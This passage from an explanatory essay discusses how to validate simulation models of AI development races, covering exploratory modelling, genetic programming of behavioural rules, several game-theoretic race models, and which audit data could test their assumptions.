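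Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, compare three ways of using data to validate economic models. The first looks for models that reproduce known patterns, then narrows their parameters. The second uses data to narrow the parameters, then compares the output with reality. The third also narrows the parameters first, but closely follows the history of a particular industry and draws on anecdotal knowledge as well as statistics. Several versions of a model could pass any of these procedures. In a working-paper version of the survey, Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta list having too many parameters among the remaining problems.

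According to a footnote in the published survey, which credits the idea to an anonymous referee, validation succeeds for a policy question if every model consistent with the data gives the same answer. By this standard, the two settings fail on whether more audits reduce incidents, because their answers differ. They pass on whether more audits lead to more fines, because fines rise in both. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the question, even when the data are the same.

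The analyst can also use this standard to improve the stress test, by requiring each setting to reproduce the record within a stated margin and then searching among those settings for the largest rise in incidents after the policy begins. If the search finds the catch-up setting, the record does not support a confident claim that more audits help. Finding nothing would be more informative than it is in an unrestricted search, but only about this model's structure.

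### What many runs can still support

The strongest reply to the validity argument is that simulations can be useful without predicting anything. Bankes made this case at RAND, a US policy research institute, in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) and developed it in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). In exploratory modelling, a run is an experiment that shows what a set of assumptions implies, which people often cannot work out in their heads when many parts interact.

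Bankes blames many failures of policy modelling on treating such models as if they could predict. Modellers build one large model, keep adding detail to make it look realistic, and then have too many inputs to test. Bankes would rather they built several small models around a specific question. The result is an argument that people can inspect, and a model may supply some of its steps. As early as 1994, *Exploratory modeling* described a prototype program that automated this kind of work and could use evolutionary search to discover policies.

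Researchers can use a simulated failure to refute a claim that a policy always works. Suppose an official argues that more audits must reduce incidents because developers dislike fines. Developers in the catch-up setting may dislike fines too, yet the audits backfire, so the official's conclusion does not follow from the reason given.

The search does not show that more audits would backfire in the real AI industry. Showing that would require evidence that real developers resemble those in the catch-up setting. Chérel and colleagues' argument from falsification has the same limit.

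Another use is what Bankes calls an a fortiori argument, in which the analyst makes every uncertain assumption as unfavourable as possible and checks whether the conclusion still holds. In the earlier scenario-discovery example, the regulator audited 20% of developers, audits detected 50% to 100% of skipped work, and skipping gained a developer $1 million to $4 million. With a fine of $45 million, the expected fine in the worst case is 20% × 50% × $45 million, or $4.5 million. That exceeds the largest possible gain, so nobody skips work anywhere in those ranges. One calculation is enough here because better detection and smaller gains can only make skipping less profitable. If an assumption's effect can change direction within its range, the worst case may lie in the middle of the ranges, and the analyst has to search for it.

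The table sets out how far this reply goes.

| Claim | What a search can contribute |
|---|---|
| More audits do not necessarily reduce incidents | One reproducible counterexample is enough, if its assumptions are plausible |
| This policy works throughout these ranges | A proof if the worst case is known, otherwise some support from a thorough search |
| The answer depends on how developers react to fines | Strong support, if changing only that reaction reverses the result |
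| The policy will cut incidents by a quarter | Nothing without evidence that the setting is realistic |
| The policy has a 10% chance of failing | Nothing without justified probabilities for the settings and structures |
| The policy is safe | Nothing about dangers outside the model |

Exploratory modelling therefore justifies the first three claims, but the last three still need evidence from outside the simulation. Bankes accepts that a finding's relevance has to be established outside the model.

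The result of a search therefore depends heavily on who decides which parameter ranges are plausible. An opponent of a rule can widen the ranges until the search finds a failure, and a supporter can narrow them until the failure disappears. Agreeing on the ranges before the search would help prevent this. The analyst should also run the same search on the existing policy, because almost any policy, including doing nothing, will fail somewhere in a large enough space.

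### Breeding the rules

Genetic programming can produce new rules, which a search over parameters cannot, because it applies selection, crossover and mutation to small programs instead of strings of numbers. It usually stores each program as a tree, and crossover swaps branches between two trees.

Suppose one rule for AI developers scores the appeal of skipping safety work as "rival's lead minus recent fines", and another scores it as "recent incidents plus pressure from investors". Swapping "recent fines" with "recent incidents" gives "rival's lead minus recent incidents". Unlike a developer with either original rule, a developer with this one skips safety work when it has fallen behind, unless recent incidents have made it cautious.

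In *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) used genetic programming on the Artificial Anasazi model. In the original model, a household that needs new farmland takes the nearest available plot. Gunaratne and Garibay suspected that real households had considered more than distance. They supplied nine factors, including soil quality, last year's yield, nearby water and the presence of other households. They also supplied four options for which plots a household knew about, from those known to its family to every plot in the valley. The algorithm could combine the factors by adding and subtracting them.

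They ran the search twenty times, each time with 50 rules per generation for 100 generations. The model's other parameters varied at random by up to 5% around the values Stonedahl and Wilensky had found by calibration. In 15 of the 20 searches, the best rule matched the archaeological record more closely than the best published calibration of the original rule.

Those best scores may be partly due to luck, because each was the best of thousands of attempts. A follow-up test is better evidence. Gunaratne and Garibay trained a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to estimate which factors mattered most for the fit. Soil quality ranked first, followed by the presence of other households. They then wrote three new rules based on these results and ran each one 100 times. The rules, given in *Evolutionary Model Discovery* (Gunaratne 2019), are to choose the best soil,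 to weigh soil quality against the presence of other households at six to five, and to weigh soil quality against moving to a different zone at five to three.

All three had significantly smaller errors than the nearest-plot rule, even though the other parameters had been calibrated with that rule in place, which should have favoured it.

Gunaratne and Garibay found rules that fit the number of households better than distance alone, which they say falsifies the assumption that distance alone drove the choice. But a rule can fit that number without being the one that households followed, and the twenty searches produced a variety of rules. Independent archaeological evidence that communities were organised across villages gives more reason to believe that company influenced the choice.

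The method can only combine the components it is given. With only addition and subtraction, it could not evolve a rule such as "stay near relatives unless the harvest fails twice". It changed only how households chose farmland, gave every household the same rule, and scored the rules by the number of households, not where they lived.

For AI races, the method could have found the strategy of starting unsafe and then copying the rival, which players in the human experiment used but the original model lacked. It would have needed only the rival's last move and a way to recognise the first round. It could not have discovered that a company might merge with its rival or move abroad unless the modeller had supplied those actions.

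Searching over rules also worsens the problem that different rules can fit the same record equally well. The Anasazi search had about 550 yearly counts to match. Records of AI governance are much shorter, and the more flexible the rules are, the more of them will match a short record. The method is therefore better suited to finding rules that fit the record and make a policy backfire than to discovering how AI companies make decisions.

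### Other models of the same race

Researchers have modelled the same questions about AI races using different assumptions, which provides another check on model structure. One of these questions is whether governments can make AI safer by restricting computing power.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the industry's resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises.

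Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, winning the race has a positive expected value, and extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have more to spend on safety as well as speed. Above that number, winning has a negative expected value, and the effect on risk reverses. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one.

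Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research, why firms would race for something they expect to be harmful. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so if its rivals are going to race anyway, it may as well try to win.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives a different condition. When competitors are alike, more expensive computing power makes AI safer only if adding resources raises performance faster than it raises safety. The effect therefore depends on a property of the technology, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the number of firms. A thorough search of either model could locate a precise boundary between helpful and harmful restrictions, but the boundary would depend on a different variable in each.

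Models also disagree about whether a greater danger of catastrophe discourages racing.

| Model | Who suffers a disaster | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' original race | The unsafe developer | Imitation selects safety once the danger is high enough |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Everyone | The shared cost cancels out and does not deter racing |
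| *Racing to Ruin* | Everyone | Firms stop if they can see each other stop, but may race forever if they can't |

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when each one compares its options. The fear of letting a rival win then determines the outcome.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result for a shared disaster, because one firm's decision can change the other's. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. Suppose the firms are level and another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. Continuing alone would then benefit the firm only if the monthly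 chance of disaster were below about 3%. Above that level, a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops gives its rival a head start and may not prevent the disaster. Racing forever, which makes disaster certain, can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

Better monitoring does not always help. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. This can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, although fast enough detection restores it. A search over the original race model could not find this effect, because that model has no delay in observing a rival's decision to stop.

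Some conclusions hold in models with different structures. More competitors make the race more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where firms plan ahead, and enlarge the dangerous middle regime in Han and colleagues' model, where developers copy success. Because the models differ in this way, their agreement is better support than the same result from a thousand settings of one model.

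But a handful of models is not a random sample of possible structures, and their authors read one another's work. Fudenberg and Koh describe Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as an extension of a 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Gan also builds on the 2016 model, and on research about patent races from the 1970s and 1980s. If all the models leave out the same thing, checking whether they agree will not reveal the omission.

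### Evidence that would narrow the ranges

Data can rule out some of the settings that fit equally well, but some kinds of data do this much faster than others. In the worked example, doubling the audit rate leads to 0.9 incidents a year with deterrence and 1.5 with catch-up. Incidents are so rare that a regulator would need roughly twenty to twenty-five years of records to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart at the 5% significance level.

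Audit results would be quicker. The regulator would carry out about 30 audits a year at the higher rate, and those audits would catch skipped work 30% of the time in one setting and 50% in the other. One to two years of results would usually be enough to distinguish the two settings.

The regulator might not have to change the policy first. At the original audit rate, about six developers are fined each year, and one or two of them are audited again the following month. In the catch-up setting, all of those repeat audits find skipped work. With deterrence, 60% find none, so the regulator should see a clean repeat audit about once a year. One such audit would rule out the catch-up setting as described, though ruling out a milder version would take more data.

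Annual totals would hide this evidence, so audit records should identify each company and give the date. Audits should also remain at least partly random. If the regulator audited only companies it already suspected, a high rate of repeat offences could reflect its choice of targets.

Incident records are still useful for estimating how often different kinds of failure occur and how much damage they do. These estimates could replace some of the figures that modellers now have to assume, including the ones Gan took from a policy scenario. But a rise in reported incidents may mean only that reporting has improved. Records of common incidents also provide little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, unless it would have the same causes.

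How companies respond to new rules is more direct evidence about behaviour. If a rule applies only to developers above a certain size, or takes effect in one country before another, researchers can compare companies subject to it with similar ones that are not. They could check whether safety testing increased, releases slowed or work moved elsewhere. However, there are only a few leading developers, and they differ in many ways besides the rules they face. A response that no model includes, such as splitting a company to stay below the size limit, would be especially valuable because it would reveal a gap in the models' structure.

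Modellers can get the most from this evidence by publishing forecasts before a policy takes effect. In the example, they would register that audits should catch skipped work about 30% of the time if deterrence dominates and about 50% if catch-up does. They would also state how they will measure the result and which settings they will discard in each case. This avoids the problem that Oreskes and colleagues found with data held back from calibration, because nobody can tune a model to results that don't exist yet.

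One correct forecast would give a model only modest support, since a wrong model can be right by luck. A series of correct forecasts about different companies and rules would be much stronger evidence. Even then, new AI systems may change what companies gain by skipping safety work, so modellers would have to keep testing the ranges they had already narrowed.
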